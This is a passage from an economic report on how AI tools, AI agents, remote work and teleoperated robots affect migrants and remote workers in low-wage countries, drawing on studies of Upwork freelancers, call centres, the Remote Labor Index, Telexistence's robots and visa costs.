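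Migrants who speak the local language well also earn more. *Language Skills and Labor Market Outcomes of Immigrants in Europe* (Aydemir and Girisken, 2026) studied 637 employed people in nine European countries who had immigrated before the age of 19. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on a reading test earned 14% more an hour. Clever or ambitious people may both learn languages faster and earn more, so the paper also estimates the gain using only differences in language skill that come from age at arrival and native language. Children who arrive before about 12 learn any language well, but how well older children learn depends on how different the new language is from their own. This second estimate was 28%. Better language skills made no clear difference to whether people had a job.

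An English course for adults in Framingham, Massachusetts, had at least three applicants for every place and chose among them by lottery. Heller and Slungaard Mumma (2023), in *Immigrant Integration in the United States*, found that taking the course raised annual earnings by an average of $2,400 from the second year onward. This 56% increase implies starting earnings of only about $4,300, presumably because many applicants had little or no pay on record. The gains were largest for people who already spoke some English. In similar studies of language and training programmes in the United States and Europe, the effect on earnings ranged from a 10% fall to a 47% rise.

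Both studies measured the effects of learning a language, and a translation app is a poor substitute for that in many jobs, such as waiting tables. It is more useful outside work. In *The use of language technologies in forced migration*, Yudytska and Androutsopoulos describe how Ukrainian women in Austria used translation software to deal with emails from their children's schools and to explain symptoms to a doctor. This kind of help lowers the cost of migrating (C in the decision rule) more than it raises pay abroad (A).

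Translation tools could even hold down migrants' pay in the long run if migrants rely on them and learn less of the language. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Language skills and translation tools for adults* warns that relying too heavily on the tools can bypass the effort that learning a language requires. Canadian researchers found that AI tools helped immigrant jobseekers with searches and résumés but did not address obstacles that have little to do with language, such as licensing rules and a lack of professional contacts, according to New Canadian Media's *AI no solution for immigrant job seekers, study finds*. Adserà and Pytliková found that fewer people moved to countries with strict language requirements for citizenship, and migrants still have to take the language exam themselves.

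The effect of translation tools on trade has better support than their effect on migration. Economists could observe what happened on eBay when a translation tool arrived. The studies of migrants show that language matters, but they don't test whether a translation tool leads more people to move or raises migrants' pay. For office workers who speak little English, the tools therefore seem more likely to reduce the gain from moving than to increase it, though probably not by much, since even the generous calculation produces few jobs. Nurses and builders can't sell their work from home even with translation, so the tools can only make moving more attractive to them.

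## When AI does the remote work itself

A company may prefer a support agent in Ohio to one in Manila because the Ohio agent writes better English or knows the product better. AI can narrow both gaps, which makes it easier to send the job to Manila. But AI can also answer customers without either agent. Remote work is especially open to this kind of automation because it already consists of receiving and sending files and messages, which software can read and write.

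Companies that are good at managing remote work also seem quicker to adopt AI. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, studied American job advertisements. If a firm's share of remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 was 10 percentage points higher, its share of advertisements mentioning generative AI in 2023 and 2024 was 0.4 points higher as a result. To isolate cause and effect, Schubert looked at firms whose rivals for staff had pressured them to offer remote work. The effect was larger at firms with return-to-office rules, perhaps because they used AI to avoid the difficulties of running scattered teams. The advertisements show demand for AI skills but not whether these firms cut remote jobs.

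### AI as an assistant

The best evidence that AI can close skill gaps comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents, many of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for an American software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let the economists compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. The assistant, which used an early GPT model, suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore.

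Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by about 30%, while the best agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. An agent with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as one with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The agents' English also became more fluent, particularly among those outside the United States.

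An AI assistant that helps the weakest agents most should favour countries where many workers are new to the job. But if each agent handles 15% more questions on average, the company needs about 13% fewer agents for the same number of questions (1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.87).

If AI makes workers more alike, clients should pay less attention to skill and more to price. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, looked for this change among 49,610 Upwork freelancers, who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They built a model to predict how many contracts a freelancer would win in a quarter, then calculated how much the prediction depended on the freelancer's self-description, education and past jobs, reputation on the site, and hourly rate. They compared how much each factor's importance to the prediction changed after ChatGPT's release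 between occupations more exposed to AI and those less exposed.

In the most exposed occupations, the weight on skill, experience and reputation fell by 7.8% relative to unexposed ones, and the weight on price rose by 1.1%. Demand also moved from expensive freelancers to cheaper ones. The changes were largest at the end of the period, so they may not be over. The data leave out anyone who had closed their account by March 2026, and those people may have lost the most work.

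Freelancers who charge less tend to live in poor countries, so this is indirect evidence that AI moves work there. But it also means a skilled freelancer in Dhaka is rewarded less for her skill.

A freelancer may not keep the time that AI saves her either. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers. Most used generative AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market, though they generally thought it would replace other people. The paper warns that once clients have the same tools, they will base prices on the faster time. Suppose a freelancer charges $100 for a job that takes ten hours, and AI cuts the time to five. Her hourly pay rises from $10 to $20. If clients then cut the price to $50, she is back to $10 an hour and needs twice as many jobs to fill her week.

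### Fewer small jobs

Early studies of freelance platforms found that AI reduced demand for freelancers in the months after ChatGPT came out. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that freelancers in exposed fields such as writing won about 2% fewer contracts a month and earned about 5% less. Highly rated freelancers did no better than the rest and may have done worse, which fits Siddiq and Zhang's finding that skill now counts for less.

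According to a summary in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found that postings for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate fell by 21% compared with more manual jobs, and postings for image creation fell by 17%. Teutloff and colleagues, whose study is covered in the same summary, found that demand for writing and translation fell most for short jobs. In fields where AI complements people, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for experienced freelancers but fell for novices.

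Novices gained the most in the call-centre study, where the employer kept giving them customers and AI helped them cope. But they lost work on platforms, where a client with a task simple enough for a novice can use AI instead of posting the job.

Several studies cited in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) suggest that a weak economy, rather than AI, could explain the decline. Comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI accounts for a general slowdown, but not for a slump limited to technology companies, which buy a lot of code and marketing copy.

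The latest declines are larger. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) cites a count by the data firm Vollna of more than 2.2 million projects posted on Upwork in 2025. Postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories.

| Upwork postings | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2025 | −32% |
| IT and networking | 2025 | −27% |
| Translation | 2025 | −20% |
| Entry-level, all fields | First half of 2026 | −29.3% |
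| All postings | First half of 2026 | −19.1% |

These counts alone can't separate the effect of AI from that of a weak economy or of clients leaving Upwork for other sites. But Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less, such as those for translating an ordinary document or designing a poster. Entry-level projects fell from nearly 15% of the total in 2024 to under 9% in 2025. With fewer such jobs, newcomers from poor countries will find it harder to build a track record.

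Huxiu reports that the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, while average income per contract fell 13%. These figures imply that total income from this work rose by about 65% (1.90 × 0.87 ≈ 1.65).

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) found that posted fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related projects than for others in the same line of work and month. These projects also combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before. However, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, which presents research by OpenAI and Upwork, reports that AI-related projects also involve more hours, so larger budgets may not mean better hourly pay.

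*The Rebundling of Freelance Work* also compares what people do in ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork. If people were simply using ChatGPT in place of freelancers, the activities most common in ChatGPT should have become a smaller share of Upwork postings. Some did, but others became a larger share. However, an activity's share can rise while the number of jobs falls.

### Testing AI on freelance projects

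The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, can complete whole freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) for the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses 240 past projects from Upwork freelancers, selected from 550 for being complete and of professional quality. They include animation, architecture, data analysis, web applications and jewellery design. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, or about $17 an hour, close to the $18 that the median freelancer asked for in Brinatti and colleagues' data.

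An agent receives the client's written brief and input files and must produce the finished work. Three human judges then compare it with what the original freelancer delivered. The agent passes if most judges think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent passes.

The best agent's automation rate was 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

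Some of this improvement came from better testing conditions. The limit on computing spending for each project rose from $30 at first to $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for other models by July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Agents could also use more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI criticised their drafts. Clients can use the same methods, so the higher scores still matter to freelancers.

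Suppose an AI agent succeeds 41.3% of the time, and the client hires a freelancer whenever it fails. Trying AI first saves money if an attempt costs less than 41.3% of the freelancer's price. For the median $200 project, that limit is about $83, minus the value of the time the client spends checking the result. An attempt that used the full $150 would lose money on the median project but save money on a project at the average price of $633, where the limit is about $261.

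Demand on Upwork has fallen most for small contracts, probably because clients can do those jobs themselves with a chatbot and don't need an agent that runs for hours. But in the July tests, agents passed long projects at least as often as short ones, so larger projects may lose their protection as agents improve.

Checking the work is difficult too. One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human judges accepted only 6.3%. A client without professional knowledge could easily accept flawed work too.

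The index also leaves out a lot of remote work. The researchers excluded projects that require talking to a client, such as customer service and tutoring, so the scores can't be applied to Philippine call centres. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the tasks are clearly defined and fairly self-contained. In an ordinary job, someone has to find out what the client wants and remember what went wrong last month. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

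AI seems to be improving across many kinds of office work at once. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI improved continuously and broadly, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few kinds of task. If so, remote workers might get some warning before AI can do most of their job, but they would have fewer safe occupations to move into. The warning could be short, because the index's best score more than doubled between July and November.

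### Call centres and software firms

Most remote workers in India and the Philippines who serve foreign customers work for companies rather than finding clients on platforms. Their industries' foreign sales were still growing in 2025.

Exports can grow while employment falls. If prices had stayed the same and every Philippine agent had handled 15% more work, as in the call-centre study, the country's 6% export growth in 2025 would have required about 8% fewer agents (1.06 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.92). But the industry's trade association, IBPAP, estimated employment at about 1.82 million in 2024 and expected it to rise to about 1.9 million in 2025. Trade associations have reasons to be optimistic, and companies can hold back hiring for years before they dismiss anyone.

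Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff. It blamed a skills mismatch and denied that productivity gains from AI were the reason. If the mismatch arose because clients wanted AI projects instead of routine coding, the distinction may not matter much to the people who lost their jobs.

Contracts also affect how quickly AI reduces employment. A client who pays by the hour for an Indian programmer will ask for fewer hours once AI speeds up the work. If the client pays a fixed price for a finished system, the Indian company keeps the savings until the contract comes up for renewal. In both cases, lower prices could lead clients to order more software, so faster programming won't necessarily reduce the number of programmers.

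### The work that AI creates

AI companies need people to label images, rate answers and write examples for models to learn from. Nearly all of this work can be done remotely. Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026* reports that demand on its platform grew by 154% in a year for data labelling and annotation, and by 329% for AI video generation and editing. Upwork doesn't give the starting numbers with these percentages, so the growth could represent few jobs.

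Pay for helping to train AI varies widely. An investigation for *Time* by Billy Perrigo (2023) found that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train models, said in 2025 that it paid its contractors about $85 an hour on average. A Kenyan lawyer or doctor paid that rate for even a few hours a week might earn more than in a local job. But model developers often want knowledge of American law or medical practice, which favours people who trained in the United States.

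The work is also unstable because developers stop needing a particular kind of example once the model has learned from it. A worker who labels photographs of street signs can lose the job because the model has become good at reading them. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 people, mostly generalists, who had been training its chatbot, and said it would hire more specialists.

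Correcting AI's mistakes has become another source of work. Listings for jobs cleaning up AI output rose by 87%, according to a *Guardian* report described in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026). Freelancers complained that clients offered too little for this work. Clients who have already paid for a draft may expect corrections to be cheap, but correcting a bad translation can take as long as starting again.

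*From Producing to Validating* (2026) warns that such work could erode freelancers' skills. As pay falls, they have less time to learn a subject properly and rely on AI to get jobs done. As their skills weaken, they become less valuable to clients, and their pay falls further. An employer might pay for training to break this cycle, but freelancers have to fund their own from a falling income. The paper presents this as a risk, and it will take years to find out whether it happens on a large scale.

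### Does AI move the work or remove it?

Carl Benedikt Frey expects AI to move far more work to low-wage countries. According to osna.fm's *AI Drives Job Outflow to Low‑Wage Nations, Oxford Economist Frey Warns*, he told the German weekly *Die Zeit* that AI makes less qualified workers more productive and that they can offer their labour from anywhere. A developer in Manila earns far less than one in Frankfurt, so a German company has a reason to switch once the two do similar work. Frey added that the job may not be lost to automation, but "for the German worker it feels the same". IESE has put forward the opposing view that AI will do the routine work rich countries once sent abroad.

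The two effects can happen together. The number of hours that low-wage countries sell depends on how many hours of work clients want in total, how much of it AI does, and what share of the rest goes abroad:

hours sold abroad = total hours wanted × (1 − AI's share) × foreign share of the rest

In a hypothetical occupation, clients want 100 hours of work and buy 20 of them abroad. AI then makes foreign workers more attractive, and their share of the remaining work rises from 20% to 30%.

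| Total hours wanted | AI's share | Foreign share of the rest | Hours sold abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 20% | 20 |
| 100 | 20% | 30% | 24 |
| 100 | 40% | 30% | 18 |
| 150 | 40% | 30% | 27 |

Foreign workers gain if AI does a fifth of the work. If it does two-fifths, they lose unless lower prices make clients want much more work done, as in the last row.

Frey's effect is limited in occupations where most of the work has already gone abroad. American clients on the platform that Brinatti and colleagues studied spent 93% of their technical support budget on foreign freelancers. Even if the other 7% moved abroad, foreign freelancers would lose income once AI took more than 7% of the total, unless clients wanted more support. The foreign share for corporate law was only 24%, so it could rise much further. A lawyer in Manila therefore has more to gain from AI than a technical support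 agent there, provided that foreign clients will trust her with the work.

So far, AI seems to affect freelancers in low-wage countries more by removing jobs than by shifting jobs toward them. With 19.1% fewer postings, they would need to raise their share of jobs by nearly a quarter to win as many as before. If they already had 70% of the jobs, they would need about 87%. Siddiq and Zhang found a shift toward cheaper freelancers, but the weight placed on price changed only slightly, which gives little reason to expect a shift that large.

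Frey's case is stronger for work that companies manage themselves, such as the work multinationals do in their own offices in India, which they have been expanding. Employees there know the company's systems and can talk to colleagues when a brief is unclear, and the Remote Labor Index doesn't test either advantage. Their jobs are safer than freelancers' for now, but usually pay local salaries. Meanwhile, freelancers who earned foreign rates for small, well-defined projects are losing work to AI.

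## Doing physical work from another country

Jobs such as nursing and bricklaying have to be done in person. Remote work can therefore replace migration only for people who would have migrated to take jobs done on a screen, and most migrants do other kinds of work.

### What migrants do for a living

In 2022, 68.4% of employed migrants worked in services, according to ILO estimates reported in Global Issues' *Migrant workers ‘indispensable’ to global economic growth* (2024). Services include banks as well as hotels and hospitals, so this figure doesn't show how many migrants work at a desk. But nearly 30% of migrant women and 12.4% of migrant men had care or domestic jobs, compared with 19.2% of non-migrant women and 6.2% of non-migrant men. In 2019, 26.7% of migrant workers were in industry, which includes construction, and 7.1% were in agriculture, according to Migration Data Portal's *Labour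 migration*. The agriculture share probably misses many harvest workers, because the ILO doesn't count seasonal workers.

Hospitals in rich countries rely heavily on migrants. The OECD (2025) counted 830,000 foreign-born doctors and 1.75 million foreign-born nurses in its member countries in 2020–21. Migrants' share of doctors rose from 21% to 28% over two decades. The OECD also describes migrants as essential in agriculture, construction, accommodation, and information and communications technology. Of these four sectors, only information and communications technology has work that is easy to do remotely.

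The United States has more detailed figures. Whiteboard Advisors, an education consultancy, published these official shares for 2023, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) found much the same pattern for 2025.

| Occupation group, United States | Foreign-born workers | Native-born workers |
|---|---|---|
| Management and professional | 36.1% | 45.4% |
| Sales and office | 13.0% | 20.1% |
| Services such as cleaning, cooking and personal care | 21.8% | 15.0% |
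| Production, transport and moving goods | 15.2% | 11.8% |
| Construction, farming and maintenance | 13.8% | 7.8% |

Nearly all screen-based jobs fall in the first two groups, which employ 49.1% of foreign-born workers. That is too high as an estimate of remote work, because the same groups include surgeons, schoolteachers and shop cashiers. Dingel and Neiman's finding that people could do 37% of American jobs from home allows a rough correction:

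- Share of all American workers in the two groups: about 62%
- Share of jobs in those groups that people could do from home: 37 ÷ 62 ≈ 60%
- Share of foreign-born workers who could work from home: 60% × 49.1% ≈ 29%

This assumes that migrants in the two groups are as likely as natives to have screen jobs. The result also includes many jobs that are hard to do from another country. Blinder and Krueger estimate that 25% of American jobs are offshorable. Starting from that figure instead gives about 20%, which is still too high because some of those jobs are factory work.

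Even if every job that can be done remotely moved abroad, roughly 70 to 80% of migrant workers in the United States would still have to be there in person. The share is probably higher in the Gulf states, where many migrants work on building sites and in private homes. Migration could fall by somewhat more than the number of jobs moved, since a worker who stays in their home country may keep a spouse and children there too. But remote work can't replace much more migration than this unless people can also do physical work from a distance.

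### How teleoperation works

Teleoperation means controlling a machine from a distance. Telexistence, a Tokyo start-up, uses it for robots that restock drinks in Japanese convenience stores. Video from the robot travels over the internet to an operator in Manila, who wears a virtual-reality headset and moves a pair of joysticks. The commands travel back to the robot's motors, and the operator sees the result a moment later. One of the company's newer robots has a camera on its head and another on each wrist, according to AWS's *Bringing a Frontier World Model to the Convenience Store*.

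This delay limits what an operator can do. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, told US senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that a message typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and its American staff, and 250 milliseconds for staff overseas. Better equipment can remove only part of the difference. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a signal needs at least 60 milliseconds to travel the 12,000 kilometres from Manila to Arizona. It needs about 15 milliseconds to travel the roughly 3,000 kilometres from Manila to Tokyo.

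If the delay is 250 milliseconds in each direction, a remotely driven car cannot respond to a child stepping into the road for half a second, plus the operator's reaction time. At 30 miles an hour, the car travels almost seven metres in that half-second. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Much longer delays are tolerable when an operator is using a robot to reach for a bottle.

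Most driverless-car companies avoid the problem by having people advise the car instead of driving it. When the software can't reliably plan a path around an obstacle, it sends a request and a person suggests one. An answer takes several seconds, but the software keeps driving in the meantime and can reject the suggestion. Tesla's staff, however, can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour if everything else has failed.

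The machine also needs a safe way to respond when the link fails. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck would pull off the road if nobody answered its request. A shelf-stocking robot can stop, leaving a shelf empty for a while. A safe response is much harder to find for a machine holding up a heavy load or a person.

### Stocking shelves in Tokyo from Manila

Telexistence has put robots in the back rooms of more than 300 FamilyMart and Lawson stores since 2022, according to Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*, an extract from a Rest of World article. About 60 people at the Manila company Astro Robotics monitor the robots around the clock. Astro had just over 30 employees doing this at the end of 2023, according to Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023).

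The robots usually work alone, and an operator takes over when, for example, a can falls over. Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore* reports that operators take over about 4% of the time, and that each operator manages up to 50 robots and earns $250 to $315 a month.

Fifty robots per operator looks like a maximum. Staffing one post around the clock takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so if the whole staff is 60, about 14 are on duty at a time, with around 21 robots each. If the 4% figure is a share of running time, an average of two robots out of 50 would need help at any moment (50 × 0.04 = 2), which is more than one person could handle. With 21 robots, an operator would be busy about 84% of the time.

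For a 40-hour week, the pay is roughly $1.45 to $1.80 an hour, about the same as in a Philippine call centre. An operator who works for a Manila company at Manila wages has a local job under the decision rule, so the job hardly changes what he would gain by moving to Japan. It may make moving harder, because a shop that can get its shelves stocked from Manila has less reason to press for work visas. Japan's working-age population will shrink by nearly 15 million over the next two decades, according to a projection that Fortune (2026) cites, but the country has been cautious about admitting more foreigners. Juan Paolo Villonco, Astro's founder, told Rest of World that the robots offer a way around this.

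It is unclear how much of the saving comes from automation. Telexistence says one robot can replace one to three hours of human work a day in a store, or 300 to 900 hours across 300 stores. Sixty operators on 40-hour weeks work a total of about 340 hours a day. At the low end, the system uses slightly more human labour than it saves, so only the difference in wages could make it worthwhile. At the high end, the robots do most of the work without operators.

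### Cashiers on a screen

A company can send part of an in-person job abroad without a robot. Since October 2023, remote cashiers in the Philippines have greeted customers by video at Sansan Chicken, a fried-chicken restaurant in New York, answered questions about the menu and taken delivery orders by phone. People in the restaurant still prepare the food, and none of them lost their jobs when the service arrived, according to *Outsourcing founder explains why a Manhattan restaurant uses a staffing firm* (Rogelberg, 2024). Asian Journal's *The Face on the Screen Is Smiling* reports that a growing number of restaurants use the service and that the remote cashiers now also process payments.

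Rogelberg estimates the pay at $2.50 an hour plus a share of tips, based on the founder's remark that his company pays 150% more than the average Philippine cashier's wage of about $1. If he meant 150% of the average, the pay would be $1.50. New York's minimum wage was about $16. Even if a dollar bought three times as much in Manila as in New York, $2.50 would buy only as much as $7.50 in New York, less than half the minimum wage for the same job in person.

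A person handles every conversation, so the number of cashiers has to grow with the number of customers. The Canadian restaurant chain Freshii ran a similar service with workers in Nicaragua, who earned $3.75 an hour when Ontario's minimum wage was 16.55 Canadian dollars. The service drew heavy criticism and ended in August 2023, though Freshii attributed the closure to a change of ownership. Rogelberg quotes an employment lawyer who said the service was legal because the labour standards of the country where the worker is apply.

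### Helping driverless cars

Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half are in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The Philippine agents need a local driving licence and good English. Only staff in the United States handle collisions and talk to the police.

Waymo doesn't disclose the agents' pay, and all seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their staff step in. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, an anonymous former Waymo operator reportedly said in 2021 that he intervened about 30 times a day, but the software has changed a great deal since then. Waymo's own figures imply an upper limit of less than two minutes of human attention per trip. Seventy agents on duty around the clock, and never idle, would supply 11,760 hours a week for the 400,000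 weekly trips that Waymo reported in February 2026.

If people drove all 3,000 cars, Waymo would need up to 3,000 drivers at a time. Instead, it uses around 35 agents in the Philippines and 35 in the United States. A migrant who drives a taxi in Phoenix is therefore much more likely to lose work to the software than to the agents in the Philippines.

Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to use remote staff overseas. Few laws prevent the others from doing the same, since Florida is the only state that requires remote operators to be in the country. But mistakes could lead to stricter rules. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote agent gave the car wrong information. Senator Edward J. Markey's office uses the case to argue for national standards, though its report doesn't establish whether the agent was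 abroad.

### Robots in warehouses and homes

The start-up Aktoria Robotics hires out operators to other robot companies. It works across the United States, India and Mexico, and its operators take over when a client's robot gets stuck or encounters an unfamiliar object, according to International Business Times' *Robots Are Taking Over Some Human Jobs* (2026). Aktoria says this costs at least 50% less than keeping an in-house team.

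Workers abroad may come to operate household robots too. Employees of 1X can take control of its NEO robot remotely, and people in the industry have discussed setting up control centres in cheaper countries, according to Particle News' *Behind the humanoid robot hype*. Customers would have to accept a stranger abroad seeing inside their homes.

Forklifts seem easier to operate remotely than cranes in some ways, because they work in enclosed spaces and can usually stop if the connection drops. Delay is a bigger problem with cranes, since an operator who reacts late can make a hanging load swing further. With either machine, somebody on site would still have to free a jammed load.

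### Operators train the robots

When an operator picks up a fallen can, the system can record what the cameras saw and how the operator moved. Engineers then train a model to make similar movements in similar situations. Telexistence has announced a partnership with Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops AI models for robots, to use the operators' data for this purpose. The two companies intend to fully automate the remaining manual work.

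Physical Intelligence (2026) reports that adding data from Weave, a company whose robots fold laundry, to a model's early training halved the number of times a person had to intervene. A robot from another company, Ultra, packed customers' orders for a full shift with 96.4% autonomy.

The number of operators depends on how quickly the fleet grows compared with how quickly the robots improve:

operators on duty = robots × share of time they need help ÷ share of time operators are busy

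The table assumes that operators are busy 80% of the time and that filling each post around the clock takes 4.2 people. Telexistence counts about 56,000 convenience stores in Japan, and the lower rows show one robot in each.

| Robots | Share of time they need help | Operators on duty | Operators employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4% | 15 | 63 |
| 300 | 2% | 7 to 8 | 32 |
| 56,000 | 4% | 2,800 | 11,800 |
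| 56,000 | 1% | 700 | 2,900 |

Astro could keep hiring for years if Telexistence expands quickly. But even 11,800 jobs would be less than 1% of the roughly 1.8 million in the Philippine outsourcing industry, and better robots could eliminate three-quarters of those 11,800.

The last few per cent may take a long time to automate, because they consist of unusual accidents. In tests that AWS describes, a large new model trained for a Telexistence robot picked up blocks of the right colour in at most 45% of simulated attempts. People who checked 183 of the training recordings found problems in half, such as a robot standing idle or a human hand in view. Outsource Accelerator quotes Lionel Robert, a robotics professor at the University of Michigan, who expects people to remain part of these systems.

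Demand for recordings to train robots has created another kind of work, which doesn't require a link to a machine in a rich country. *AI robots' 'physical' education* (Christopher, 2025) describes a man in southern India who folds hand towels all day to show robots how people move. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything* reports that other companies have workers wear gloves or exoskeletons that force them to move as a robot would. KION reports that some Japanese and South Korean ventures collect such data in Southeast Asia because labour there is cheaper. Encord charges clients up to $1,000 an hour for data from people guiding robot arms, according to the Miami Herald, but this is the price of the data, not the worker's wage. Like people who label photographs, these workers may lose their jobs once the models have learned enough.

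### Jobs that still need someone there

In late 2026, the robots in these cases handle drinks, parcels and laundry, which a robot can usually drop and pick up again. They also do nearly the same task in every shop or warehouse. A plumber works in a different building each day and has to reach pipes that nobody placed with a robot in mind. Construction, repairs and much fruit picking are hard to do remotely for the same reason. An operator in Manila could make the decisions, but the employer would still have to buy a machine able to climb the stairs, crawl under the sink and grip a corroded pipe.

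Only part of a carer's work is physical. A carer who lives with an old man may help him out of bed, wash him, cook, remind him to take his pills, keep him company and notice when he seems unwell. Somebody abroad could remind him and keep him company by video, and watch for falls at night. Prithwiraj Choudhury, a professor at the London School of Economics, expects remote work to become widespread within five to 20 years in workplaces that now require staff to be present, and mentions monitoring patients in their homes as one possibility (LSE's *The world is your office* (2026)).

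Washing and lifting a person are much harder to do remotely. The operator would have to feel how hard the machine was pressing on fragile skin, which video alone doesn't convey. If the link fails, a machine in a shop can safely stop, but one lifting a person could leave them hanging halfway out of bed. Somebody would need to be close enough to help within minutes, and paying that helper would use up much of the money saved by employing the operator abroad.

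Remote helpers are therefore more likely to reduce the number of carers a country needs than to replace carers entirely. Suppose a quarter of carers' hours go on company, reminders and keeping watch, and people abroad take over all of it. Seventy-five carers could then do the physical work that 100 did before, but they would still have to do it in person. Foreign-born doctors may be able to do more of their work from abroad than foreign-born nurses, since a doctor can read a scan or hold a consultation from another country if licensing rules allow it.

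## How firms choose between a visa and a remote hire

The developer in Johannesburg needs a job offer whether she works remotely for a London firm or moves to London. An employer that wants her skills can sponsor a visa, hire her where she lives, or hire someone already in London. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from the United States, where companies ask for many more skilled-worker visas than the government issues.

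### What each hire costs

A worker on a visa costs the firm a rich-country salary plus the price of the visa. A remote worker usually earns less, but employing somebody abroad brings expenses of its own. If the two are equally skilled, the firm does better with the visa when:

value of presence > (W + V ÷ T) − (w + e)

W is annual pay in the rich country and w is the remote worker's annual pay. V is the one-off cost of the visa, T is the number of years the worker stays, and e is the annual overhead of employing someone abroad, such as payroll fees and legal advice. The value of presence is the firm's annual gain from having everyone on site, where work is easier to coordinate and data is easier to protect.

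Suppose, using invented figures, that an American firm could pay an engineer $120,000 on an H-1B visa, plus $6,000 in ordinary visa and legal fees, or $40,000 in India, plus $10,000 in other employment costs.

| Case | Visa cost a year | What presence must be worth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fees, stays six years | $1,000 | $71,000 |
| Extra $100,000 fee, stays six years | $17,700 | $87,700 |
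| Extra $100,000 fee, leaves after two years | $53,000 | $123,000 |

Clients of the Indian software company that Clemens studied paid about $75,000 a year more for staff on site. A firm that put the same value on having workers there would sponsor the visa in the first case and hire remotely in the other two.

The formula leaves out the risk that the worker won't get a visa. An average of 450,000 people a year competed for 85,000 visas in the H-1B lotteries for 2021 to 2026, according to *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand* (Borjas, 2026). Their odds were about one in five. Since 2026 the lottery has favoured better-paid jobs, so the odds are worse for junior staff. Workers selected in March cannot start until October, while a firm can often hire a remote worker within weeks.

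### Three ways to hire abroad

A firm that opens a foreign branch or subsidiary keeps the most control. It registers in the worker's country, runs a payroll there and pays local tax on the profits. Setting this up can take months, so it makes sense mainly for a sizeable team.

Hiring a contractor is much quicker. The worker sends invoices and handles her own taxes. But if she works full time under the firm's direction, a local court or tax office may decide she is really an employee, and the firm could owe back taxes, pension contributions and holiday pay.

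An employer of record is a local company that formally employs a worker for a client firm. It runs the payroll and charges the client a fee, while the client directs the worker's daily tasks. A firm can hire one person in a country this way without registering there. Some countries restrict the arrangement, though. Germany, for example, generally limits how long a company can lease the same worker to one client.

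These arrangements don't always protect the firm from foreign tax on its own profits. If a remote worker regularly agrees contracts on the firm's behalf, her country may decide that the firm has a "permanent establishment" there and tax part of its profits, so a saleswoman in Johannesburg is a bigger tax risk than a programmer.

American tax law also favours developing software at home. Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the cost of domestic research and software development immediately, but they must spread the cost of foreign development over 15 years. On $50,000 of development work in India, with corporate tax at 21% and a 5% discount rate, the delay costs the firm roughly $3,000. That is too little to offset a pay gap of $80,000, but it may matter to a start-up short of cash.

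Remote hiring also creates security problems, such as applicants using false identities. American prosecutors said in 2025 that North Korean IT workers had used stolen or fake identities to get remote jobs at more than 100 American companies. Identity checks make remote hiring slower and more expensive, and honest applicants from countries that employers know little about may suffer most.

### What firms did when visas ran short

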